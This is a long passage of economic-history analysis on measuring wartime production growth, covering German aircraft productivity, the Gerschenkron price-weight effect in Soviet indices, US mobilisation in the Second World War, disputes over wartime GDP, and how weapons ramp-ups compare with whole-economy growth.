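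Working hours per plane also suggest that productivity grew substantially under Speer. An average Ju 88 took 100,000 hours in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941, and by September 1943 Junkers needed about 7,000. At Siebel, a smaller firm, the number of workers needed for final assembly of one Ju 88 fell from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943, which the auditor attributed mainly to assembly lines. Hours per plane fell faster before Speer, so the finding that productivity grew fastest then still holds.

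Part of the fall in hours may reflect work that moved to suppliers. In *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) name outsourcing and learning as main causes of productivity growth in the industry.

The aircraft industry is also a weak test of Speer's reforms, because the aviation ministry kept most of its independence from him until March 1944. The audits show that a large industry could expand in step with the armaments index without his reforms being the main cause, but not whether those reforms worked for tanks or ammunition. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to study other industries, and in 2009 they still limited their claim of continuity to "at least in the aircraft industry".

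Even so, the audits change the date from which the ramp should be measured. A forecaster who starts in 1942 would conclude that a determined government can triple arms production in two and a half years. If firms first needed the plants and experience they had gained since 1938, reaching the same output took about six years.

### Why early prices give faster growth

The measured growth rate of Soviet industry as a whole depends heavily on the price weights, because its branches grew at very unequal rates. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *Aggregative Growth Trends*, estimate that between 1928 and 1937 output grew by 3.3 percent a year in textiles, 6.9 percent in food, 17.1 percent in iron and steel and 42.3 percent in transport equipment.

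The Gerschenkron effect, named after the economist Alexander Gerschenkron, is the tendency for measured output growth to be faster at early-year prices than at late-year prices, as in the earlier example of radios and bread. It occurs when the goods whose output grows most also become cheaper relative to other goods, as they often do when factories move to mass production. These goods have more weight at early-year prices, so their rapid growth raises the total more.

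Suppose an economy makes only tractors and cloth. Over nine years, tractor output grows 50-fold and the price of a tractor falls by 80 percent, while the output and price of cloth stay the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors made | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Price of a tractor | 100 roubles | 50 roubles | 20 roubles |
| Bolts of cloth made | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Price of a bolt | 10 roubles | 10 roubles | 10 roubles |

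At year 1 prices, total output rises from 1,000 roubles to 5,900, a factor of 5.9, and doubles every three and a half years. At year 10 prices, it rises from 920 roubles to 1,900, a factor of 2.1, and takes eight and a half years to double. Tractors make up 85 percent of the final year's output at year 1 prices and 53 percent at year 10 prices.

The effect reverses if the fast-growing good becomes more expensive. If the price of a tractor had risen from 20 roubles to 100, the early prices would give 2.1 and the late prices 5.9. That could happen if a material runs short during a ramp, so a forecaster can't assume that early prices always exaggerate growth.

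### Soviet growth from 1928 to 1937

Western economists spent decades trying to replace the official Soviet growth figures with better ones. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison 2000) compares their results. Gerschenkron, writing for the RAND Corporation in 1951, valued Soviet machinery at 1939 American prices. *A dollar index of Soviet petroleum output, 1927-28 to 1937* (Gerschenkron and Nimitz 1952) used the same prices for petroleum products. Richard Moorsteen valued civilian machinery at Soviet prices from three different years. Abram Bergson estimated gross national product (GNP) at factor cost, which is roughly what goods cost to produce before sales taxes and subsidies.

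The table gives output in 1937 as a multiple of its 1928 level, along with doubling times calculated over those nine years. Some machinery estimates start from the economic year 1927/28, which makes little difference.

| Estimate | Prices | Ratio, 1937 to 1928 | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, official | "1926/27" | 11.0 | 1.31 | 2.6 years |
| Machinery, Gerschenkron | US, 1939 | 5.3 | 1.20 | 3.8 years |
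| Machinery, Moorsteen | 1928 | 17.9 | 1.38 | 2.2 years |
| Machinery, Moorsteen | 1937 | 8.9 | 1.27 | 2.9 years |
| Machinery, Moorsteen | 1955 | 5.5 | 1.21 | 3.7 years |
| National income, official | "1926/27" | 3.9 | 1.16 | 4.6 years |
| GNP, Bergson | 1928 | 2.75 | 1.12 | 6.2 years |
| GNP, Bergson | 1937 | 1.62 | 1.06 | 12.9 years |

Bergson's two estimates cover the same economy over the same nine years, but the doubling time is twice as long at 1937 costs as at 1928 costs. At 1950 costs his ratio is 1.60, almost the same as at 1937 costs, so most of the change in relative prices that affected the index had happened by 1937.

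Gerschenkron's machinery index uses only American prices from 1939, so it can't by itself show how much the choice of prices affects measured growth. But the 5.3-fold rise he found is close to Moorsteen's result at 1955 prices, probably because American factories had long been mass-producing vehicles and machines, so American prices in 1939 resembled those of the later, more industrial Soviet Union.

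Tractors and motor vehicles account for much of the gap between Moorsteen's estimates. Harrison (1997) reproduces Moorsteen's data on their prices and weights in *Soviet industrial production, 1928–1950*. Their combined share of the value of machinery output rose from about 1 percent in 1927/28 to 37 percent in 1937, even though their prices fell by more than half. At 1927/28 prices, they would have made up about 60 percent of machinery output in 1937.

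Whether machinery prices rose or fell depends on the weights. By 1937 they had risen 43 percent if weighted by the 1927/28 product mix, but fallen 29 percent if weighted by the 1937 mix.

The choice of price year made little difference in industries that changed less radically. Warren Nutter estimates that iron and steel output rose 4.2-fold between 1928 and 1937 at both 1928 and 1955 prices, and that textile output rose 1.34-fold at 1928 prices and 1.38-fold at 1955 prices. Price weights therefore matter most to a forecaster when a few new or rapidly improving products provide much of the growth.

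The prices of 1937 are better than those of 1928 for extending a trend beyond 1937. A further rise in tractor output would have added to the economy only what tractors were worth by then. Extrapolating from 1928 prices would value each tractor as if it were still as scarce and expensive as it had been nine years earlier.

### Official prices and hidden inflation

The official national income figures are much higher than Bergson's estimate at 1928 costs, and the Gerschenkron effect cannot explain the gap, since both rely on early prices. Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, gives Bergson's estimate as 11.9 percent growth a year and the official claim as 16.7 percent, which is slightly more than the official ratio in the table implies. Bergson attributed the difference mainly to the way Soviet officials priced new products, but Rosefielde cites recalculations by Stanley Cohn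 that suggested other causes as well.

Soviet planners set many factories' output targets in roubles. To stop managers from meeting the targets by raising prices, they valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". But many machines made in the 1930s had not existed in 1926/27. Officials therefore often valued a new product at its price when mass production began, or at its average price over the first three months.

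New products usually entered the Soviet index at a high price, because early production was small and inefficient and the general price level was rising. Bergson's data imply that the general price level rose at least threefold between 1928 and 1937. If a new machine cost 500 roubles at first and 200 roubles once the factory had learned to make it, the planners would still count it as 500 roubles of output. Managers thus had an incentive to introduce new products and to argue for high initial prices.

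Western scholars called the resulting exaggeration hidden inflation. They generally did not believe that Soviet statisticians had invented the figures. Nutter (1959), in *The Structure and Growth of Soviet Industry*, considered output data for individual industries more reliable than the official total. The growth rate could be too high even if a factory reported the right number of machines and its ministry added them up correctly.

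According to Harrison, the main problem was that planners never updated the prices of old goods. Cloth kept its low price from 1926/27, while new machines entered at the higher prices of the 1930s. In 1937, heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50 percent of industrial output at the planners' prices, but only 35 percent at factory wholesale prices. The fastest-growing industries therefore had too much weight in the total.

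Incomplete coverage also exaggerated Soviet growth, as it did German growth. The official figures for 1928 left out small workshops, whose business then moved to large factories that the statisticians counted. Harrison's correction for this omission lowers the increase in industrial output between 1928 and 1937 from 4.5-fold to 3.7-fold.

For machinery alone, however, the official index was not too high. Corrected for small workshops, it rises tenfold by 1937, while the geometric mean of Moorsteen's results at 1928 and 1937 prices rises 12.6-fold. Machinery prices were falling when measured with the 1937 product mix, so new machines did not enter the index at inflated prices relative to old ones.

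During the war the same pricing rule made growth look slower than it was. The prices of existing Soviet weapons fell by more than 50 percent on average between 1941 and 1943, as factories moved from craft methods to mass production. New and improved weapons then entered the index at low wartime prices, while older models kept their high peacetime prices. By 1944, defence production was 3.1 times its 1940 level according to the official index and 3.9 times according to an independent estimate at constant pre-war prices, which correspond to doubling times of 29 and 24 months. Harrison therefore rejects the common presumption that the lowest estimate of Soviet growth is the most reliable.

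### Chained indices and new products

A chained index reduces the Gerschenkron effect by updating the prices regularly. Statisticians calculate growth over each short interval at prices from that interval, then multiply the results, instead of comparing the first and last years at one set of prices.

In the tractor example, output grows 1.9-fold from year 1 to year 5 at year-1 prices, and 2.43-fold from year 5 to year 10 at year-5 prices. Chaining these gives 4.6-fold growth, compared with 5.9-fold at year-1 prices throughout. If statisticians use the later prices in each interval, the two links are 1.47 and 1.73, and the chained result is 2.5, compared with 2.1 at year-10 prices throughout. Linking through one intermediate year therefore reduces the ratio of the higher result to the lower from 2.9 to 1.8. The geometric mean of the two chained results is 3.4.

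The result of chaining depends on which years serve as links, so there is no uniquely correct figure. From Moorsteen's data, Harrison calculates that Soviet machinery output rose 33-fold between 1928 and 1955 when he compares the two years directly, and 43-fold when he links them through 1937. Both calculations use the geometric mean of early- and late-price results. He thinks the chained figure may be preferable because it uses more information. A chain with more links would need continuous price series, which do not exist for Soviet industry in this period.

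Chaining also does not solve the problem of a new product. Suppose factories make no tractors in year 1, then make 10 in year 2 and sell them for 50 roubles each, while cloth output stays at 900 roubles. At year-2 prices, total output rises from 900 to 1,400 roubles, a multiplier of 1.56. At year-1 prices, the multiplier is unknown because tractors had no price in year 1.

In theory, the missing price is the choke price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy a tractor. If it was 60 roubles, the multiplier is 1.67, and if it was 200 roubles, 3.2. Nobody can observe this price, because no sale takes place at it. Statisticians can wait until year 3, when they have two years of tractor prices to link, but then the index shows no growth in year 2. Linking more often would not help, because the product would still be missing from the start of the interval in which it first appeared.

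Another approach is to treat the new product as a version of an old one. When Soviet factories replaced the Fordson-Putilovets tractor with the International, which was twice as heavy and powerful, Moorsteen counted each International as two Fordsons. This works if the products differ only in the amount of something measurable, such as power, but not if the new one does something no earlier product could do.

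An output index understates growth if it treats a better product as equal to the one it replaces. Nutter tracked civilian machinery with 38 product series, which were so broad that each could miss a shift to better models. Moorsteen used 191 series and adjusted for some of the improvements. Using 1928 prices for both, Nutter found an 11.4-fold rise by 1937 and Moorsteen a 17.9-fold rise. Harrison attributes Nutter's lower growth rates to his cruder treatment of new products, and Moorsteen believed that even his own figures understated growth.

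## From weapons output to the growth of the whole economy

A price-weighted index can cover a whole arms industry, but most takeoff estimates concern a whole economy, and an arms industry usually starts as a small part of one. American aircraft output in 1940 was worth $552 million. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Gross National Product for United States* averages about $101 billion for that year, so aircraft, including all their parts, made up about 0.55 percent of the country's output. By 1944 the value of aircraft output had grown 30-fold and its share had reached 8 percent. How much such a ramp adds to the whole economy depends on the industry's starting share and on what the extra workers and machines would otherwise have been doing.

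### Weighting each industry by its share

An economy's growth is the sum of each industry's growth, weighted by the industry's share of value added at the start:

growth of the economy = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is an industry's starting share of total output and g is the growth of its real value added over the period. The formula is exact if all output is valued at starting-year prices, because each term is then the industry's extra output divided by the starting total. An industry with 0.5 percent of output that grows thirtyfold in four years has a g of 29 (30 − 1), so it contributes 0.005 × 29, or 14.5 percent.

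Using annual rates here can easily give too low a figure. Thirtyfold growth in four years is 134 percent a year, and 0.5 percent of that is 0.67 percent a year, or less than 3 percent over the four years. This calculation holds the share at 0.5 percent, but the share rises every year.

The 14.5 percent is only one term in the sum, and the rest of the economy may shrink as the industry grows. The table starts from an economy with an output of 100 and compares three assumptions about where the industry got its workers, machines and materials.

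| | All inputs were idle | Half idle, half converted | All inputs were converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing industry, from 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Rest of the economy, from 99.5 | 99.5 | 92.25 | 85 |
| Total after four years | 114.5 | 107.25 | 100 |
| Annual multiplier of the total | 1.034 | 1.018 | 1 |
| Doubling time of the total | 20 years | 40 years | never |

The industry itself doubles every ten months in all three cases. The conversion columns assume that a worker or machine adds as much value in the new industry as in the old one. If workers and machines add less value in the new industry, the economy's total value added falls even as that industry grows.

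Growth in the first column comes late. The total rises by only 0.7 percent in the first year but by 8 percent in the fourth, when the industry is no longer small. A fifth year at the same pace would raise it by more than 17 percent. That growth would also require more idle inputs, enough to produce a fifth of the original economy's output, and few economies have that much idle. For the whole economy to double in four years without taking anything from other industries, the growing industry would have to start with 3.4 percent of output instead of 0.5.

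### The American record, 1939 to 1945

The United States war economy grew much faster than any of these examples, since aircraft were only one of many industries that expanded. The GDP figures below come from BEA. The industrial production figures come from FRED's *Production, Sales, Work Started and Orders*, an annual OECD series for American industry excluding construction.

| Year | Real GDP, billions of 2017 dollars | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Industrial production, annual multiplier | Doubling time |
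|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1,312 | 1.08 | 9.0 years | 1.23 | 3.4 years |
| 1940 | 1,428 | 1.09 | 8.2 years | 1.15 | 4.8 years |
| 1941 | 1,681 | 1.18 | 4.3 years | 1.26 | 3.0 years |
| 1942 | 1,999 | 1.19 | 4.0 years | 1.15 | 5.1 years |
| 1943 | 2,339 | 1.17 | 4.4 years | 1.21 | 3.6 years |
| 1944 | 2,525 | 1.08 | 9.1 years | 1.08 | 9.5 years |
| 1945 | 2,500 | 0.99 | falling | 0.86 | falling |

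From 1940 to 1944, real GDP grew fast enough to double every 58 months, and industrial production fast enough to double every 52. Military aircraft output doubled every 12 months by number and about every 9 by weight. A forecaster who uses the aircraft figure as the growth rate of an industrial economy overestimates that economy's growth rate by a factor of five or six.

US industrial production grew by 23 percent in 1939, faster than in 1942 or 1943, and hardly any of that growth came from war work. The country was recovering from a steep recession that had cut output by a fifth in 1938, and output in 1939 had only just returned to its 1929 level. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) notes that manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941, before the United States entered the war. Measuring wartime growth from 1938 therefore counts the recovery as part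 of it.

DBnomics' *Final products and nonindustrial supplies* reproduces a monthly Federal Reserve index of finished goods and supplies. The index rose by 39 percent between December 1941 and December 1943, a period that excludes the recovery. At that rate, it would double in just over four years.

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, points out that by 1944 more than half of the Federal Reserve's industrial production index was based on hours worked, which statisticians marked up for assumed productivity gains. He considers most of those assumptions optimistic. If they made half of the 1944 index 20 percent too high, industrial production grew 1.73-fold from 1940 instead of 1.89-fold, and its doubling time was 60 months instead of 52. Only a very large error would mean that industrial production had grown nearly as fast as a weapons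 programme, or had not grown at all.

Munitions were a large part of the U.S. economy by 1944. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Survey of Current Business* (1945) puts munitions output that year at $59.1 billion, or about 28 percent of GNP. That share is approximate, because the War Production Board measured munitions in "standard" dollars and the GNP figure is in current ones. Munitions made up roughly 40 percent of manufacturing, by Field's estimate. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, reports that total military spending, which also includes soldiers' pay, rose from 2 percent of national income in 1940 to 45 percent in 1944 at constant prices.

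### Converting civilian industry

We can use those shares to estimate how much of the military build-up came out of civilian production. Multiplying Harrison's military shares by his GDP estimates gives a rise in real military output of about $480 billion between 1941 and 1943, at 1990 prices, and a fall of about $175 billion in all other output. Conversion therefore supplied more than a third of the increase. From 1940 to 1944 it supplied only about 15 percent, because civilian output was still growing in 1941 and had begun to recover by 1944. The American case lies between the first two columns of the invented example, and closer to the first than most countries at war could expect to be.

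In January 1942, the Commerce Department estimated that the country could meet the president's proposed 1943 defence budget of $56 billion by cutting production of consumer durables by 70 percent, business investment by 80 percent and basic consumer goods by 4 percent. The College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three* describes this estimate as the basis for the country's armaments plans.

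The outcome was close to the plan, at least for investment. Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, reports that real private investment fell by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943 and never rose above 55 percent of its 1941 level during the war. Manufacturers stopped making new cars for civilians. Housebuilding had grown strongly from 1939 to 1941, and the war cut it off. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Was World War II good for the American economy?* (2011), the economic historian Alexander Field writes that the postwar housing boom started about where the earlier one had ended. Official figures for total real consumption, by contrast, rose slightly between 1941 and 1943.

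So conversion mainly displaced durable goods and investment, which helps explain why people could tolerate it. They could keep using old cars and houses for a few years, but they could not put off buying food. The civilian economy was therefore relying partly on its existing stock of goods, which it could not have done indefinitely.

Converting back to civilian production also took time. In the three months after Germany's surrender, munitions output fell by only 9 percent from its average earlier in 1945, and the U.S. Department of Commerce found little increase in civilian production. Cancellations were slow to pass through layers of subcontractors to the steel mills, so the mills' books stayed full of orders that nobody needed. Car and refrigerator makers needed thin sheet steel, but much of it went into incendiary bombs and food cans. Factories also had to stock parts before they could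 start assembly at scale. The department described the result as "a minor log jam". A model that moves capital instantly between industries omits these delays.

### Workers, hours, plant and productivity

By 1944, four-tenths of the American labour force was in defence work, counting soldiers, the forces' civilian employees and workers in the arms industries. Higgs's table puts the share at 1.8 percent in the 1940 fiscal year and 40.3 percent in the 1944 fiscal year. The civilian labour force stayed at about 55 million while the armed forces grew by almost 11 million, so these shares imply that defence work took on roughly 25 million people. About 7 million of them, on balance, came from other jobs and about 8 million from unemployment. The remaining 10 million or so were additions to the labour force, including teenagers who left school, women who had been working at home and older people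 who came out of retirement. (People did not necessarily move straight into defence work. A retired clerk might have replaced a younger one who went to a tank plant.)

The official unemployment rate fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944. The 1940 figure counts people on government relief projects as unemployed. If they count as employed, the 1940 rate was 9.5 percent, and fewer of the new workers had been idle.

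People also worked longer hours. The average week in manufacturing rose 19 percent, from 38.1 hours to 45.2, and it lengthened in most other industries. Many more people worked night shifts, which got more output from the same machines.

The number of people at work, including soldiers, rose by about 39 percent between 1940 and 1944. If every civilian's week had lengthened as much as a factory worker's, total hours would have risen by about 60 percent. Real GDP rose by 77 percent, so output per hour grew by between 10 and 27 percent, and most of the growth in GDP came from more labour. On the lower official estimate of output that was current in 1975, output per hour may not have grown at all.

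New plant is harder to include in this account. Higgs notes that the government financed two-thirds of the investment in manufacturing plant and equipment between July 1940 and June 1945. A BEA series in DBnomics' *Industrial (line 11)*, which appears to record government spending on industrial buildings in millions of dollars, rises from 23 in 1939 to a peak of 3,437 in 1942, then falls by almost half in 1943. Field estimates that government-owned plant added 8 percent to the private stock of manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. If the private stock stayed level over those three years, the total grew by 39 percent, a rate that would double it in a little over six years. The aircraft industry's floor space doubled in little more than a year, so its expansion was far from typical of manufacturing as a whole.

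Several of these sources could raise output only once. By 1944, only 1.2 percent of the civilian labour force was unemployed, so there were almost no unemployed workers left to hire. A second 19 percent increase in hours would have meant a 54-hour week. Civilian employment had risen from 48 to 58 percent of the population aged 14 and over, even with millions of men in uniform. Another rise in the same proportion would have taken it to 70 percent. Conversion also runs out once all the car plants are making tanks.

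Investment and productivity gains can raise output repeatedly. Automation could make labour a repeatable source of growth too, if machines can do the work and factories can keep making more machines. But that would be a different kind of economy, and the growth rates of 1941 to 1943 aren't evidence for it, because they came mostly from hiring available workers, which could only be done once.

### Whether the boom was real

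Some economists question the official GDP series, which the argument so far has taken at face value. The dispute dates back to the war, when Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, worried that counting weapons and consumer goods in the same total required a decision about what an economy is for.

For peacetime, Kuznets counted only consumer goods and additions to the capital that will produce them, so he excluded soldiers' pay and ammunition. He regarded protection from foreign enemies as a precondition of economic life, not one of its products. For a war of national survival, he accepted victory as a second purpose alongside consumer welfare, but he insisted that this exception be brief.

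His revised wartime series was still far below the official one. He left out the pay and subsistence of the armed forces, and he marked down certain munitions that he thought the government had overpaid for. He also thought the Commerce Department had allowed too little for inflation, and he estimated that the official price index was 13 percent too low by 1944.

Higgs goes further and removes all military spending, in a series he calls GNP*. He reasons that defence is at best an intermediate good, like the fuel a factory burns, which helps produce the things people want but isn't one of them. The table gives the rival estimates as he compiled them, with 1939 as 100.

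| Estimate | 1941 | 1944 | 1946 | Ratio, 1944 to 1940 | Doubling time, 1940–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 | 126.9 | 192.7 | 153.1 | 1.79 | 4.8 years |
| Commerce Department, 1975 | 125.9 | 172.5 | 149.3 | 1.59 | 6.0 years |
| Kuznets, revised | 121.8 | 135.8 | 151.0 | 1.25 | 13 years |
| Kuznets, peacetime concept | 121.7 | 122.1 | 146.5 | 1.12 | 24 years |
| Higgs, GNP* | 119.4 | 105.4 | 144.8 | 0.97 | falling |

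The peacetime concept still includes tanks, ships and military buildings, as additions to a military capital stock. GNP* leaves those out too.

Definitions matter more here than any error in counting. All the estimates in the table show the economy growing quickly up to 1941. After that, the official estimates show a boom and then a slump in 1946, while Kuznets and Higgs show slow growth or decline and then a recovery in 1946. Higgs concludes that real prosperity returned only after the war.

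Even the two official estimates differ by more than a year in doubling time. The most likely reason is the price of weapons. Field explains that the government began developing a price index for defence spending in the late 1970s and later extended it back to the war years, when it shows prices falling. When prices are lower, the same spending counts as more real output.

Defenders of the official accounts replied that the government needed GNP to measure how much the country could produce and how far it could shift production toward weapons. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, explains that the older definitions would have shown the economy shrinking whenever private consumption fell, even while war spending was expanding output elsewhere. An official who relied on such a figure would have concluded that the country was running out of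 capacity while it was adding more. According to Higgs, the Commerce Department later conceded that Kuznets was right about prices but never made the corrections.

Higgs's critique makes the official series hard to defend as a measure of how well people lived. He estimates that real consumption per person fell by more than 6 percent between 1941 and 1943, while people worked longer hours in more dangerous conditions. But a takeoff estimate is usually about how much an economy can make, so tanks count as output even if they didn't raise anyone's standard of living.

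Higgs replies that no neutral measure of production exists, because any total needs price weights, and prices in a command economy no longer reflect what people would freely pay. The government rationed materials, controlled prices and banned the production of many consumer goods. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, and the range of the official estimates alone, from 1.59 to 1.79, suggests how uncertain it is. But it isn't a good reason to think that production failed to grow. Higgs himself lists 297,000 aircraft and 86,338 tanks produced between mid-1940 and mid-1945 and calls the physical scale "awesome".

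His series is more useful for the narrower question of how much wartime output could be used to produce more output, as an industrial explosion requires. Tanks produce nothing, but a machine tool in a tank plant might add to later output if it can be used for other work. Higgs suggests that a measure counting only military capital with some civilian use would fall between GNP* and Kuznets's peacetime concept. By either of those measures, output in 1944 was within about 12 percent of its 1940 level. The wartime boom was therefore a real increase in production, but little of it went into goods that could be used to produce more.

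In a later article, *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, Higgs (2004) makes a similar case about capital. Official data for 1942 to 1945 record net private investment of minus $6.2 billion and net government investment of $99.4 billion. He argues that most of the government investment had little or no value beyond its contribution to winning the war.

Comparing two years with relatively little military production avoids much of the dispute. Field treats 1941 and 1948 as peacetime years, because barely 5 percent of real defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941. Real GDP, as measured by the BEA, rose by 35 percent over those seven years, a doubling time of 16 years, compared with four at the wartime peak. This comparison leaves out capacity that the country had in 1944 and then dismantled, so it understates what an all-out effort can produce, but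 it is a better guide to the growth that lasted.

### Learning by doing and falling productivity

The economist Robert Gordon has argued that wartime mobilisation laid the foundations for postwar productivity growth. The usual explanation is learning by doing. As a shipyard or aircraft plant builds more units of the same design, its workers become more skilled and the cost of each unit falls. The 4.6-fold gain in airframe weight per worker between 1941 and 1944 looks like strong evidence for this.

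Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that manufacturing as a whole became less productive. He measures total factor productivity (TFP), the output an industry gets from a given combination of labour and capital. He estimates that TFP fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, and by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944. It had risen by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Field (2008), in *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, found a milder version of the same pattern in the private economy outside farming, where TFP kept growing but more slowly than before or after.

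Productivity can rise in every weapons plant while falling across the whole economy. Suppose 100 workers each make $10 worth of cars an hour, and 50 of them move to an aircraft plant, where they each make $2 worth of aircraft an hour at first and $8 after a few years. Productivity in the aircraft plant has quadrupled, but average hourly output across all 100 workers has fallen from $10 to $9, because the aircraft workers still produce $2 an hour less than they did making cars.

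American factories went through this kind of change repeatedly. Field gives the example of a plant that stops making B-24 bombers, replaces its special-purpose machine tools and starts on the larger B-29. Costs fall during each production run but jump between them, so data on either model alone show only falling costs. He also points to shortages, hoarding of materials and stop-start production from 1942 onwards.

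As with the Soviet tractors, measured weapons output depends on how many units of the old model each unit of the new one counts as. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24 on average, but the government was the only buyer, so there was no market to test whether a B-29 was worth three B-24s. Commerce Department economists had so little data during the war that they assumed munitions prices were flat.

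Field's method is open to the opposite objection. He deflates the value of manufacturing output with consumer price indices, but munitions prices rose much less than consumer prices, which Higgs regards as well established. Field's method would therefore understate munitions output, and productivity with it. With munitions at 40 percent of manufacturing, real munitions output would have to be about 30 percent higher than his method implies to cancel the fall in TFP between 1941 and 1944. That is plausible, since the cost of most individual aircraft models fell by a quarter to a third. Field replies that such model-by-model figures miss the jumps between models, and he accepts that his estimates for the war years are uncertain.

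The comparison of 1941 with 1948 does not have this problem, because factories were making few munitions in either year. A sceptic might still object that the 1948 capital stock includes government-built plant that was useless in peacetime. Leaving out all government-owned plant in both years would reduce capital growth from 6.75 percent a year to about 3.9 percent. Since Field gives capital a weight of 0.3, TFP would then fall by about 0.5 percent a year instead of 1.4 percent, after more than a decade of rapid gains.

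Field cites similar findings from other build-ups. A 1946 government study concluded that labour productivity in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914, and later research found a negative effect in the first years after the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era increases in defence spending.

Factories did learn by doing, but much of what they learned was specific to products they soon stopped making. In Field's view, the mass production of ships and aircraft had little relevance to the postwar economy because that mix of products never recurred. A forecaster who applies one bomber's learning curve to a whole economy assumes that the economy will keep making the same things, which it probably won't in a rapid build-up.

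### Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union

The economies of other countries at war grew more slowly. Harrison estimates that American GDP in 1944 was 1.87 times its 1938 level. British GDP peaked in 1943 at 1.27 times its 1938 level, a doubling time of 14 years, and German GDP reached 1.25 times its 1938 level in 1944, a doubling time of 19 years. Harrison attributes part of the American lead to the United States having much more unused capacity in 1938.

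The table compares combat aircraft output with GDP for the same two years, using Harrison's figures. Military shares are at constant prices, except for Britain's, which are available only at current prices.

| Country | Combat aircraft, 1944 as a multiple of 1942 | GDP, 1944 as a multiple of 1942 | Highest military share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.0 | 1.21 | 45% (1944) |
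| Germany | 2.9 | 1.05 | 70% (1943) |
| Soviet Union | 1.5 | 1.32 | 61% (1942 and 1943) |
| Britain | 1.3 | 0.98 | 55% (1943) |

Germany and the United States multiplied their aircraft output by almost the same amount, but the American economy grew four times as much. The Soviet Union had the fastest-growing economy in the table and one of the slowest increases in aircraft output. In these four countries, the growth of a weapons programme was almost no guide to the growth of the whole economy.

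Soviet GDP grew by 19 percent in 1944, as fast as American GDP in its best year. This was a base effect, because the German invasion had cut Soviet GDP by about a third between 1940 and 1942, and in 1944 it was still 13 percent below its 1940 level. Some of the increase presumably came from territory that the Red Army had retaken.

The Soviet economy from 1940 to 1942 is the clearest case of conversion among these countries. Harrison calculates that the Soviet Union moved 44 percent of its national product from civilian to military use in those two years. The largest two-year shifts elsewhere were 43 percent in Japan (1942–1944), 38 percent in Britain, about 32 percent in the United States and 29 percent in Germany. His figures imply that Soviet military output more than doubled between 1940 and 1942 while civilian output fell by more than two-thirds. Soviet factories built 24,400 tanks and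 self-propelled guns in 1942, about two and a half times the rate of late 1941. A forecaster who looked only at tank production would have mistaken the Soviet economy for one of the fastest-growing in the world.

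## Famous ramps and the cases left out

Forecasters use weapons programmes because there are few other records of customers wanting a product as fast as factories could make it, though these programmes are a poor guide to a whole economy. Denain and Rivière collected six of these demand shocks and compared each product's annual multiplier before and after the shock. The table adds the doubling times and two measures of how much growth accelerated. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

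| Product | Multiplier, before and after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Ratio of multipliers | Ratio of logarithmic growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25, 2.8 | 37 months | 8.1 months | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57, 4.47 | 8.8 months | 5.6 months | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32, 1.91 | 30 months | 12.9 months | 1.4 | 2.3 |
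| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0, 4.65 | no growth | 5.4 months | 4.65 | undefined |
| FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11, 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0, 1.7 | no growth | 15.7 months | 1.7 | undefined |

Denain and Rivière give a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for "the most comparable cases", which covers the fighters, the shells and both countries' tanks. It leaves out rubber, which accelerated most, and drones, which accelerated least. With all six cases, the range would be 1.2 to 4.65.

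Leaving out rubber is reasonable because American producers built the industry from almost nothing. They took four years, and growing 4.65-fold each year for four years would mean total growth of more than 460-fold, which is only possible from a tiny base.

The drone figure has a different problem. Denain and Rivière write that FPV production started in artisan workshops and rose to over 2 million a year. But at a multiplier of 1.32, an output of 2 million implies about 870,000 three years earlier, which is too many for artisan workshops. The multiplier is close to the 1.29 implied by their recent trend for drones of every kind, a doubling every 33 months. The FPV figure therefore probably describes the whole drone market, where millions of consumer drones hide the faster growth in military ones. Counted separately, military drones might have had the largest acceleration in the table instead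 of the smallest.

### Ratios of multipliers and ratios of growth rates

Denain and Rivière divide multipliers, but a forecaster could instead divide logarithmic growth rates (the natural logarithms of the multipliers), which gives the same answer as dividing the doubling times. American fighters went from doubling every 37 months to doubling every 8, so their growth accelerated 4.6-fold by this measure, compared with 2.2-fold when dividing multipliers.

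The order of the cases also changes. American tanks accelerated more than Soviet tanks if one divides multipliers, but less if one divides growth rates, because American tank output was already doubling every nine months before the shock. Drones rank last when one divides multipliers, but ahead of both tank cases when one divides growth rates. Rubber and shells have no growth-rate ratio because their growth rate before the shock was zero.

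The choice of method greatly affects forecasts when someone applies an acceleration to a new product. Dividing multipliers assumes that a shock adds a fixed amount to the logarithmic growth rate, whereas dividing growth rates assumes that it multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. Suppose a product's output is growing by 10 percent a year, and a shock accelerates it as much as the war accelerated fighters. Output would then double every 9 months under the first assumption and every 19 months under the second. If output was already doubling every year, the order reverses, with doubling times of 5.5 months under the first assumption and 2.6 months under the second.

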